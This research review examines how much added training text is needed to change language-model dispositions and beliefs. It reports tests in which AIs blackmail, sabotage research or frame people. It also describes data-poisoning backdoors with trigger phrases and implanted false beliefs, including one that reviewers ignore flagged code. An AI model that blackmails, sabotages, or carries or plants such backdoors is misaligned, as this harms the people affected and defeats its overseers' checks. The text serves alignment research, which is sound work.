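An added document can demonstrate good behaviour, such as an AI reporting its own bug. It can give reasons for that behaviour, such as that other people will rely on the code. Or it can describe the AI's character, such as by saying that it is honest even when honesty puts it at a disadvantage. Most of the documents discussed so far combine at least two of these, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

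The clearest evidence that reasons help comes from conversations, not documents. Kutasov and colleagues finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like their tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only the transcripts in which the AI didn't use the unethical method. For a second set, they told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. These responses discussed the AI's values much more than those in the first set.

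The final rates in the table are averages over three tests, in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Added training conversations | Tokens | Misalignment rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15 |
| AI resists and reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 |
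| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

Demonstrations alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. In the published examples, the AIs behave well with or without the extra instruction, and the visible difference can be small. In a response written without it, an AI that assesses damaged boats mostly analyzes its goals and rejects sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two. In a response written with it, an AI decides against falsifying performance data after working through its duty to be open, the rules against tampering and the unfairness of the measure it is being judged by. Limiting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain why some sets helped more than others.

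In the advice conversations, the user is tempted to break the rules and the AI only gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The model is therefore unlikely to have just memorised the right answer to one kind of scenario.

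The AI's responses in these conversations mattered a great deal. Normally, Claude's last step was to rewrite every response to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, nearly as high as with no added conversations. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' prompts raised the rate only to 2 percent. But the final rewrite could have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so this is strong evidence that careful writing matters and somewhat weaker evidence that the reasons do.

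Reasons probably also help in plain documents, but the evidence is less direct. Tice and colleagues' short documents always gave reasons along with the AI's action, so we can't tell from their success how much the reasons helped. Google DeepMind recommends planning the "why" of every document, but it didn't test this recommendation separately.

General descriptions of an AI's character can influence behaviour too, as Hu and colleagues' documents about reward hacking did. Kutasov and colleagues compared several styles of document about Claude's constitution. Some said that Claude follows the constitution, and some said that AIs in general do. Others claimed that AIs which follow it in one respect also follow it in others, which the researchers hoped would link the different behaviours. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts,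 or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The researchers think that open discussion lets the model explore the details instead of treating them as orders.

A model can learn a description of a trait without acting on it. Google DeepMind asked its models questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the intended traits. Its early midtrained models did better on this test before they reliably showed the traits in conversation. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap for false facts. When asked directly, the eight models they tested gave the false answer at least 95.8 percent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, training on the false facts raised the share of choices based on the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with matched training on the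 true facts.

Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic, because the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail less. But these models were trained on different amounts and mixes of text, and more text could have improved both memory and behaviour without one causing the other. Descriptions also seem to need examples. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on a set of rules carried over less well to rules that the documents described but never demonstrated.

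A model can also associate a description with the wrong character. After training on documents about the constitution, the experimental Claude models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained even when later training included answers that followed the constitution closely, and Kutasov and colleagues also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

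## How much text must be added?

Three million tokens of carefully written advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in one set of tests on a Claude model, while a more general set of documents was still bringing improvements at 350 million tokens. No formula reliably predicts how much text is needed, because the effect depends on what the text says, when the model trains on it and what training follows. Counting good and bad examples is still a useful first step, because the gap between the effect predicted from the count and the actual effect shows how much these other factors matter.

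### A simple count

Suppose a corpus contains g documents in which an AI behaves well and b documents in which it behaves badly. The simplest rule is that a model trained on them expects good behaviour as often as the documents show it:

P(good) = g / (g + b)

Deleting a fraction r of the bad documents leaves (1 − r)b of them. Since only the ratio of good to bad matters, a developer can reach the same rate without deleting anything by raising the number of good documents from g to g/(1 − r). The number to add is

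g/(1 − r) − g = g·r/(1 − r)

With 20 good documents and 80 bad ones, the rule predicts good behaviour 20 percent of the time. A filter with r = 0.9 deletes 72 of the bad documents and leaves 8, so the predicted rate rises to 20/28, or 71 percent. Adding 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 180 good documents to the original set instead gives 200/280, also 71 percent.

The number to add depends on how many good documents the corpus already has. If it had only 2, adding 18 would match the filter, but either edit would raise the share of good documents to just 20 percent. Matching a filter that deletes more of the bad documents also takes more additions. In the original example, matching one that deletes 99 percent of them would take 1,980 new good documents, and no number of additions could match deleting all of them.

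Real filters also remove some good documents. If a filter deletes a fraction r of the bad documents and a fraction s of the good ones, it multiplies the odds of good behaviour by (1 − s)/(1 − r). Starting from 20 good and 80 bad documents, a filter that removes 90 percent of the bad and half of the good leaves 10 good and 8 bad, which raises the predicted rate of good behaviour from 20 to 56 percent. Adding 80 good documents instead would give the same rate. If s equals r, the predicted rate stays at 20 percent however much text the filter deletes.

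### Testing the count on matched models

Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining corpus, but adding 5 billion tokens helped far more. This doesn't refute the counting rule, because the rule covers only documents that show how an AI behaves, and a word list that removes every page mentioning "OpenAI" also removes a lot of other text.

A better test is to fit the rule to two of their models and check whether it predicts the others. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of good documents throughout training lowered the odds of a bad answer on the matched questions from 0.81 to 0.10. If the rule holds, the amount of good text grew eightfold, so the original corpus held the equivalent of 0.8 billion tokens of good documents and 0.6 billion tokens of bad ones.

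The next table uses those two amounts to predict the rates of bad answers before post-training, in percent.

| Documents added | Tokens | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in midtraining only | 500 million | 33 | 6 |
| Good, after midtraining | 500 million | 33 | 1 |
| Bad, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 89 | 51 |
| Bad, in midtraining only | 500 million | 59 | 67 |
| Bad, after midtraining | 500 million | 59 | 74 |

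The predictions are poor, and different starting amounts wouldn't fix them. A rule that only counts documents must predict that 5.5 billion tokens of good text have a larger effect than 500 million, but before post-training, the 500 million had the larger effect when they were added late. By the same arithmetic, each token added after midtraining had the effect of about 140 tokens spread through training. Post-training reduced that ratio to about nine to one.

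Adding good documents early may still make the change last longer. The model that got good documents throughout training got the same 500 million tokens during midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion more during pretraining. The extra 5 billion brought no visible benefit before post-training. After post-training, the model that got them gave bad answers about half as often as the midtraining-only model when there was no system instruction. Each figure comes from a single training run.

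*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes further training an already trained 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents. The paper says that documents added late may have an unusually strong effect, but that mixing them in from the start might still work better.

### Relevance and what the filter leaves

The fit also gives a rough estimate of how much relevance matters. The blocklist flagged about 50 billion tokens across pretraining and midtraining, but under the counting rule the original corpus was equivalent to only 1.4 billion tokens of purpose-written synthetic documents. On average, a flagged web token therefore counted for about a thirty-fifth as much as a synthetic one. This estimate assumes the blocklist flagged all the relevant web text, and it applies only to questions that the synthetic documents closely matched.

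The combined model, with filtering and good documents throughout, is harder to interpret. If the filter had removed only bad examples, the rule would predict a rate of 5.3 percent, close to the measured 4.2. But the blocklist removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad. If it removed 95 percent of the good examples, it must also have removed about 97 percent of the bad ones to produce the filtered model's rate of 30.9 percent. With so few bad examples left and billions of tokens of new good documents added, the rule would then predict a rate of 0.3 percent.

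The measured rate was more than ten times that. Some of the remaining bad answers may be noise from a small model that misreads questions. Others may come from text about people, which the filter left in place and a count of AI documents does not include.

One way to repair the rule is to give every document a weight w:

P(good) = Σ w over good documents / Σ w over all documents

A document that comes late in training or closely resembles the test would get a large weight, and a passing mention in an old web page would get a small one. The weights would differ between tests, so a developer would have to measure them again for each one. The repaired rule can be made to fit almost any result afterwards and predicts little in advance, but it does explain why a raw token count is a poor guide.

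Finetuning examples can affect behaviour far more per token than midtraining documents. Baines and colleagues used 190 million midtraining tokens to teach a model to follow a charter instead of maximising profit, then reversed its preference by changing 164 of 8,192 finetuning examples. In their experiments, which ranged from 1 million to 1 billion midtraining tokens, the content of the finetuning examples affected behaviour more than the number of midtraining tokens did.

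### Dose curves for implanted facts

Facts are easier to study than dispositions because a researcher can invent one and check whether the model accepts it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained several commercial and open models on false claims, usually with 40,000 synthetic documents but sometimes with as few as 10,000 or as many as 80,000. More documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried, as did more passes over the same documents in Llama 3.3 70B.

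The false claims fell into three groups. The mildest concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as an aeroplane landing safely when it had crashed. The second group concerned earlier events, and the third contradicted basic knowledge. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and reasoned about which was more likely. Scores on this test fell as the claims became less plausible.

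The amount of text needed depends on how the developer tests for success. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when shown the inverse cube and inverse square laws side by side, it identified the inverse cube law as false. A developer who looked only at the physics problem would have thought the training included enough documents.

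Larger models didn't seem to need more documents. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the least plausible claims, and overall belief was roughly constant across the three. Results were similar for OpenAI's models and for a set of models that differed only in size. But the researchers warn that more advanced models might be able to recover their original knowledge.

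Slocum and colleagues later found a clearer threshold by training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, scores on direct questions were already high at 10,000 documents. Adding more documents continued to raise scores for blatantly false claims, and on a harder test that compared the true and false versions.

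Developers can repeat documents instead of writing some new ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer different documents, the model believed plausible claims about as much as before, but believed blatantly false claims less. One false claim was that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in it fell from 80 to 50 percent when the team used 2,000 different documents, each repeated about 20 times, instead of 40,000. A developer could probably save money by repeating documents to teach an AI trait that the model already finds believable, but a surprising trait may need more different documents.

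The value of variety may also depend on how much text is added. Wang and colleagues compared 1 million tokens of varied documents with 1 million tokens of paraphrases of a single description, and found that both worked about equally well on the hardest test. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents and found that variety helped the model apply a claim in new settings. Perhaps the model is still learning from paraphrases when the corpus is small, although the two teams' tests also differed.

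### A dose curve for a disposition

O'Brien and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how the amount of text affects a disposition, using the quarantine documents described earlier. They generated 1.8 billion tokens of documents and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on each of nine progressively larger samples, keeping everything else the same.

Adding 10 million tokens had little effect. Adding 100 million or more made misalignment much less common than in the model without the documents, and 300 million worked best. At 300 million, the average misalignment rate on tests unlike the bad finetuning data was 19 percent. It stayed about level up to 750 million tokens and reached 26 percent at 1.8 billion. The rate of risky advice rose more than this average.

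The useful range thus started well above the 1 million to 5 million tokens that were usually enough to implant a false fact. Part of that gap must come from differences in models and methods, but it makes sense for a disposition to need more text. The quarantine documents had to teach the model a new word, the bad behaviour attached to it and the good behaviour that should appear elsewhere, and the model then had to retain this through thousands of examples of bad advice.

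The rise at higher doses may be specific to this method, because every quarantine document included an example of bad behaviour. The effect of documents that show only good behaviour might level off instead. But those documents could still displace other text, and the ability losses that Tice and colleagues measured give developers some reason not to add more than necessary.

### Teaching Claude Why

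Kutasov and colleagues report the most extensive results on text quantity for commercial models. Their first document experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction. They gave a base model Claude's constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that followed the constitution. They trained another base model on those stories and then on ordinary chat examples. This model misbehaved significantly less in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than one trained on the chat examples without the stories.

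Adding more text reduced misbehaviour further. The team built a larger collection of documents about the constitution and added about 30 million tokens of the stories about a psychologically healthy AI. Adding the stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. A large document set that emphasised positive stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

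They also compared document sets of different sizes, giving every model the same chat training afterwards. A varied set of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment where the benefit would stop.

Unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' sweep, the smaller sets weren't random samples of the larger ones. The mix of documents differed slightly between sets, so a larger set could have done better because of its mix rather than its size. Kutasov and colleagues, who know the documents best, expect that this made no noticeable difference. The fall in blackmail was also large, but the exact slope of the curve is less certain than its direction.

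The quality of the text could matter more than the amount. In the conversation experiments described earlier, nearly tripling the dataset in which the AI reasoned about its values lowered misbehaviour only from about 3 percent to about 1 percent. A dataset of 3 million tokens of advice did as well as the larger set.

Three million tokens is not a general recommendation, because the figure comes from polished conversations given to a model that had already been trained as an assistant. Plain documents for a base model serve a different purpose, and using both gave the best results.

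Adding enough text to bring the failure rate on one test to almost zero can also leave the wider disposition in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. A developer who used only the blackmail rate to decide how much text to add would have stopped too early.

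Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether the documents' effect lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- one with only general chat and tool-use examples
- one with constitution documents followed by the same examples
- one with the documents followed by high-quality conversations about avoiding harm
- one with the documents followed by conversations about the model's own values

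All four versions went through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model less harmful. The advantage from the documents and good conversations persisted, and the team reports that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. The version without documents also improved.

This training was favourable because the rewards pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating. They also lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale, because they ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models.

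In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers sped up improvement without adding any user requests. They kept the harmful requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. The model's behaviour on the temptation tests improved somewhat faster, presumably because the training looked a little less like ordinary chat.

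### Share, count or ratio

A developer who wants to repeat these experiments on a larger corpus has to decide what to hold constant. Tice and colleagues' added text was about 1 percent of their corpus. Keeping that percentage in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would require 150 billion tokens of added text. That is about 200 million documents at the average length of their short documents, or roughly 76,000 for each of the 2,671 situations they wrote about. Generating them would cost only about $75,000 at their reported price, but it would be difficult to write that many without heavy repetition.

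If the absolute count matters instead, the developer could reuse the 500 million tokens that worked late in training, which would be 0.0033 percent of the same corpus. Keeping the amount added late in training in proportion to the corpus would require about 14 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as many, even leaving aside the 1 percent figure.

The counting rule implies that added text should be measured as a ratio of good text to offending text. Holding this ratio constant gives the same answer as holding the share constant when two corpora have the same composition. Tice and colleagues added about one token for every nine that their blocklist flagged in pretraining. If the blocklist flagged the same proportion of a 15-trillion-token corpus, keeping that ratio would again require 150 billion added tokens. But if text about dangerous AI doubled as a share of the web, a constant ratio would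 require twice as many good documents for a corpus of the same size, while a constant share would require no more than before.

The results from Claude are evidence against using share of the corpus to decide how much text to add late in training. Adding roughly 350 million tokens cut blackmail by more than half, though that would be only about 0.002 percent of the corpus if the base model had trained on 15 trillion tokens. A plausible explanation is that the effect of new documents depends mainly on how much other text the model trains on around the same time and afterwards, and less on how much it trained on months before.

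Diluting synthetic documents with ordinary text at the same training stage has mixed effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text, or using fewer synthetic documents, reduced a model's internal bias towards the implanted subject. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages, which had a similar effect on this bias but did not weaken the implanted belief much.

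Diluting ineffective documents with ordinary text doesn't make them work, however. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested documents meant to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. Misalignment was above the baseline when half the training documents were ordinary text, and slightly higher when 90 or 99 percent were. The number of synthetic documents fell from about 56,000 to 1,500 across these mixtures, so the test can't separate the effects of their share and their number.

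### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

The strongest evidence for an absolute count, rather than a share of the training data, comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make a model misbehave. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

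Planting 250 documents worked at every model size but planting 100 did not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team trained each combination three times, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

It is tempting to conclude that a few hundred good documents could change a disposition too. But a small extension of the counting rule shows why the two cases may differ. Let k stand for the strength of the model's initial expectation, measured in documents:

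P(new behaviour) = g / (g + b + k)

A trigger phrase that the attacker made up appears nowhere else in the corpus, so b is zero and the size of the corpus drops out. The attacker needs only enough documents to outweigh k. A disposition such as honesty already has many documents against it, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. If k is 50 and a small corpus has 100 opposing documents, 250 new ones give a rate of 63 percent. In a corpus 20 times larger, with 2,000 opposing documents, the same 250 give 11 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

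The attacker also wants a narrow effect. In another attack by Souly and colleagues, a trigger phrase made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They counted the attack as precise if similar-looking phrases did not cause the switch. A developer teaching honesty wants a broad effect, because the model should be honest even in situations that share no words with the training documents. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching attack, so even a triggered behavior may not last indefinitely.

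One of their experiments tested something closer to a disposition. They finetuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of harmless data had little effect. But the model kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

A small number of examples can sometimes change a model's behavior generally, as about 295 examples of bad career advice did in work by Paulo and colleagues. Nothing else in that finetuning stage opposed those examples, which fits the idea that a fixed number can be enough when the text comes last and little other text counteracts it. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining.

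### When share matters

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that adding a large number of documents can have almost no effect. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the details when biographies were 30 percent of the text, and about 80 percent of them when biographies were 40 percent.

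Training for longer didn't help when biographies made up a small share of the text. At 20 percent, a 70-million-parameter model processed each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A small model reduces its prediction error more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing rare biographical facts, and it starts storing those facts only when they appear often enough to change that.

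The two studies are compatible if the amount of information the model must learn matters. Learning to write gibberish after one phrase takes very little capacity, while the 410-million-parameter model was supposed to memorise biographies of 1.28 million people. A simple disposition is probably closer to the gibberish trigger in the capacity it needs. A long constitution with many exceptions needs more, but far less than a million biographies.

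Larger models could store the biographies even when they made up a smaller share of the training data, so an amount of added text that fails in a test on a small model may still work on a larger one. Gu and colleagues also found that when the share was low, it helped to use a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, or to rewrite the facts more compactly. By analogy, a developer with a small model and little room in the corpus might do better to cover fewer rules and repeat each one more often.

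No single unit of measurement fits all these results. For text added late in training, the absolute number of relevant tokens seems the most useful starting point, and 100 million to 500 million is a reasonable range to test for general documents. A developer can draw random samples of different sizes from one pool, train a model on each, run the usual post-training, and compare the models on tests that don't resemble the documents. For text spread through pretraining, it is safer to assume that the amount needed grows with the amount of opposing text, since nobody has shown otherwise for a disposition.

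The doses in the table below are for added text only. The effects come from different tests, so a lower rate in one row doesn't mean that row's method works better.

| Study | Model size | Dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 billion, and commercial models of undisclosed size | 10,000 to 80,000 documents | Belief in false claims rose with the dose |
| Slocum and colleagues | Mostly 70 billion | 500 to 40,000 documents, up to about 20 million tokens | Belief usually appeared between 1 million and 5 million tokens |
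| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training | Bad answers fell from 45 to 9 percent; after post-training, 13 percent against 35 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 500 million tokens after midtraining | Bad answers fell from 45 to 1 percent; after post-training, 15 percent against 35 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 120 billion | 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens | Little effect at 10 million, best at 300 million |
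| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | Over 300 million tokens of documents | Blackmail fell from over 60 to 25 percent |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | About 30 million tokens of stories, on top of other documents | Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | About 85 million tokens of test-like conversations with reasoning | Misbehaviour fell from 22 to about 1 percent |
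| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed | 3 million tokens of advice conversations | Misbehaviour fell from 22 to about 1 percent |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | The trigger worked at every size |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | Biographies as 30 or 40 percent of the text | Recall was near zero at 30 percent and about 80 percent at 40 |

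## Does added text replace the old tendency or only cover it?

Added text seems to replace what a model learned earlier if the model already found the new content fairly plausible. If the new content contradicts something basic, the model tends to retain the old knowledge as well. Most of this evidence comes from implanted facts. Evidence about dispositions is more limited, and some of it suggests that the added text only covers the old tendency, since a Claude model behaved much worse when the AI in a test scenario had a different name.

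A misalignment rate on a single test can't separate the two possibilities. Let q_old be the rate of bad behaviour that earlier training produces, and q_new the rate that the added text teaches. For a prompt x, a simple model is

P(bad | x) = m(x) × q_new + (1 − m(x)) × q_old

m(x) measures, from 0 to 1, how far the new text governs the response to prompt x. For illustration, suppose q_old is 40 percent and q_new is 2 percent. On a test that resembles the added documents, m might be 0.95, which gives a rate of about 4 percent. If m is also 0.95 for every other kind of prompt, the new text has replaced the old tendency. If m drops to 0.2 when the prompt looks different, the rate there is about 32 percent, and the new text has only covered the old tendency. Real cases can fall anywhere in between.

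Four kinds of test should give different results in the two cases.

| Test | If the text replaced the old content | If the text only covered it |
|---|---|---|
| A task that depends on the new content without mentioning it | The model uses the new content | The model falls back on the old |
| A challenge, such as a counterargument | The model keeps its answer | The model gives it up |
| A reading of the model's internal activity | The new content looks like anything else the model learned | The new content looks false or out of place |
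| A new name, role or setting | Behaviour stays the same | The old behaviour returns |

Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it, because a cover can be wide enough to include the test.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues ran the first three tests on implanted facts. They use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in pretraining, and measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation. They compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two less compute-intensive ways to change what Llama 3.3 70B treats as true.

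The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights directly. It treats part of the network as a table that links subjects to attributes, and overwrites one link at a time, such as the temperature linked to baking a cake. The team broke each description of a false world into single-sentence edits.

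The experiment used 24 false facts, and another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one detail but not a coherent account, and using more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help.

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality. Models used the implanted fact in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it, except for the most blatant falsehoods. One SDF model, trained to believe that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, built this into a trading algorithm it was asked to debug. The documents were all in English, but models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

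When challenged, SDF models kept repeating false claims more often than prompted models did. One such claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. The team told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted model dropped the claim and gave the true result. The models generally differed in the same way when the team asked them to find errors in a text containing the false fact, or had Claude argue against it for four turns.

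Extra reasoning made little difference to beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). When Qwen3-32B was instructed to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. This is limited evidence that the beliefs are deep, because current models may have had little training in questioning what they take to be true.

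A better test for pretence is to give the model a reason to stop pretending. The team put models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Models told to pretend that a false claim was true often stopped pretending. The SDF models kept to their false facts much more often, at least for subtle technical claims and for events within the period their training data covered.

When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often gave up the false fact. But the original model also often accepted the false account when the search returned that instead. The models were deferring to the search results, so the SDF models' return to the truth isn't evidence that the old belief had survived. This deference is still a practical problem for a developer whose model can search the web.

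### Linear probes

The third measure looks inside the model. While a network processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers:

P(true | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activity, and if the probe works, true and false statements differ along that direction. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on general-knowledge questions, then applied it to implanted facts. They counted an implant as a success if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

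Both prompting and SDF passed the ordinary probe test for most facts. But the prompted models had abandoned the same kinds of fact when challenged, so this probe evidently can't detect every case where added text only covers the old tendency.

The team therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, including the implanted ones, and tested it on the one left out. This probe had a good chance of finding any single direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false. The table shows the results for SDF beliefs.

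| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
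| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Detected |

Even if a probe can detect an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. The team examined what a strict probe had learned and found that it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up the tone of the documents that taught the model the facts. The team also implanted true facts to control for this, but that may not remove the effect entirely. For subtle technical claims, the probe and the model's behaviour give conflicting evidence, so it is reasonable to call the replacement partial.

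### What this means for a strong learned prior

The blatant falsehoods most clearly covered the old belief without replacing it. Like the Claude model that Wang and colleagues trained on inverse cube gravity, Llama used the false law in physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Llama could still use either law, and the form of the question determined which one it used.

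If dispositions behave like facts, whether added text replaces the old tendency or only covers it depends on how strongly the model expects the old behaviour. The untouched model of Tice and colleagues chose the bad action a little under half the time, and Claude models without the added documents blackmailed someone about two thirds of the time. These rates suggest an expectation much weaker than a model's confidence in the inverse square law, which is a reason to expect that good documents can replace the old tendency to a fair extent.

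The claims in the documents also matter. A document claiming that AI systems never lie would be closer to the gravity case than a story in which one AI admits an error, because the claim contradicts every news report of an AI that lied, while the story contradicts nothing the model has learned. This is an inference from results about facts to dispositions, and Slocum and colleagues say they haven't tested values or larger systems of connected beliefs.

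*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that in two small Llama 3 models, beliefs that started near 0 or 1, measured with a probe, moved more than beliefs in the middle. This only appears to conflict with the finding about plausibility, because these were related beliefs, such as whether schools had updated their science lessons after the discovery of a new planet, and not the implanted facts themselves. A belief that starts near 0 also has more room to rise.

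Its results on those related beliefs address more directly whether added text only covers the old tendency. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on false baking advice raised the probe's score for the advice by 0.53 and for its consequences by 0.27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for the advice rose by 0.38, while the score for its consequences fell by 0.02. The larger model had apparently learned the claim without connecting it to much else. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 related statements for each fact.

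### When a role absorbs the training

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows how to deliberately cover a model's old tendency without replacing it. They trained a model on conversations that supported a false fact, with a system prompt saying that the fact was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer asserted the fact. In their explanation, the training changed how the model plays a part but not its ordinary truthful answers. Inoculation prompting, described earlier, uses much the same effect.

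Labelling the documents as false didn't do this. The team put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic text meant to make a language model believe something untrue. Belief in the blatant falsehoods fell, but belief in more plausible facts hardly changed, even though the model could easily identify the notice when asked. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF made no difference either.

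These results partly address the worry that a model will recognise stories about good AIs as synthetic and disregard them. Llama recognised many of the documents as machine-written and still learned from them. The risk is greater if the training text tells the model to act good. For example, a conversation that opens with an instruction to play an ethical AI might teach the model to be ethical only when it receives that instruction.

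### Testing the tests on a known cover

To learn which tests can detect a cover, it would help to try them on a case where one is certainly present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide such a case in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, although their goal was different. SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, and they wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt.

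Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in tags. They then put facts the model hadn't trained on in the tags. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tags or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

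This belief is designed only to cover the old one, since the model should stop asserting the false fact once the tags are empty. Still, when the model answered questions about the fact's consequences or made rough estimates, it used the false fact nearly as often as a model trained with SDF on that fact alone, except when the fact concerned events after the training data ended.

The trained model also passed a test of its internal activity. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while the model answered. The count was high when the original model dealt with a false fact, but the trained model's count for false facts was about as low as for true ones.

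The old tendency reappeared when the user pushed back. The test had the user ask whether the statement was accurate, then ask whether the model was sure, and finally claim that authoritative references said the opposite. The model passed if it asserted the fact at both the start and the end. Models with ordinary SDF passed more often. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tags. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and it made the belief rate harder to trust because the model had now trained on almost the same measure.

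Prompted beliefs in the Llama experiments showed the same pattern. They did well on indirect use and on an ordinary probe, but poorly under challenge. A developer who wants to know whether added documents have replaced the old tendency should therefore give most weight to challenges and changes of context, and little to a good probe result.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time, but in at most 20 percent of cases did so without citing the prompt. It mostly treated the tags as an instruction. This is only one model, but the result suggests that a method that changes a small model's beliefs may not change a larger model's.

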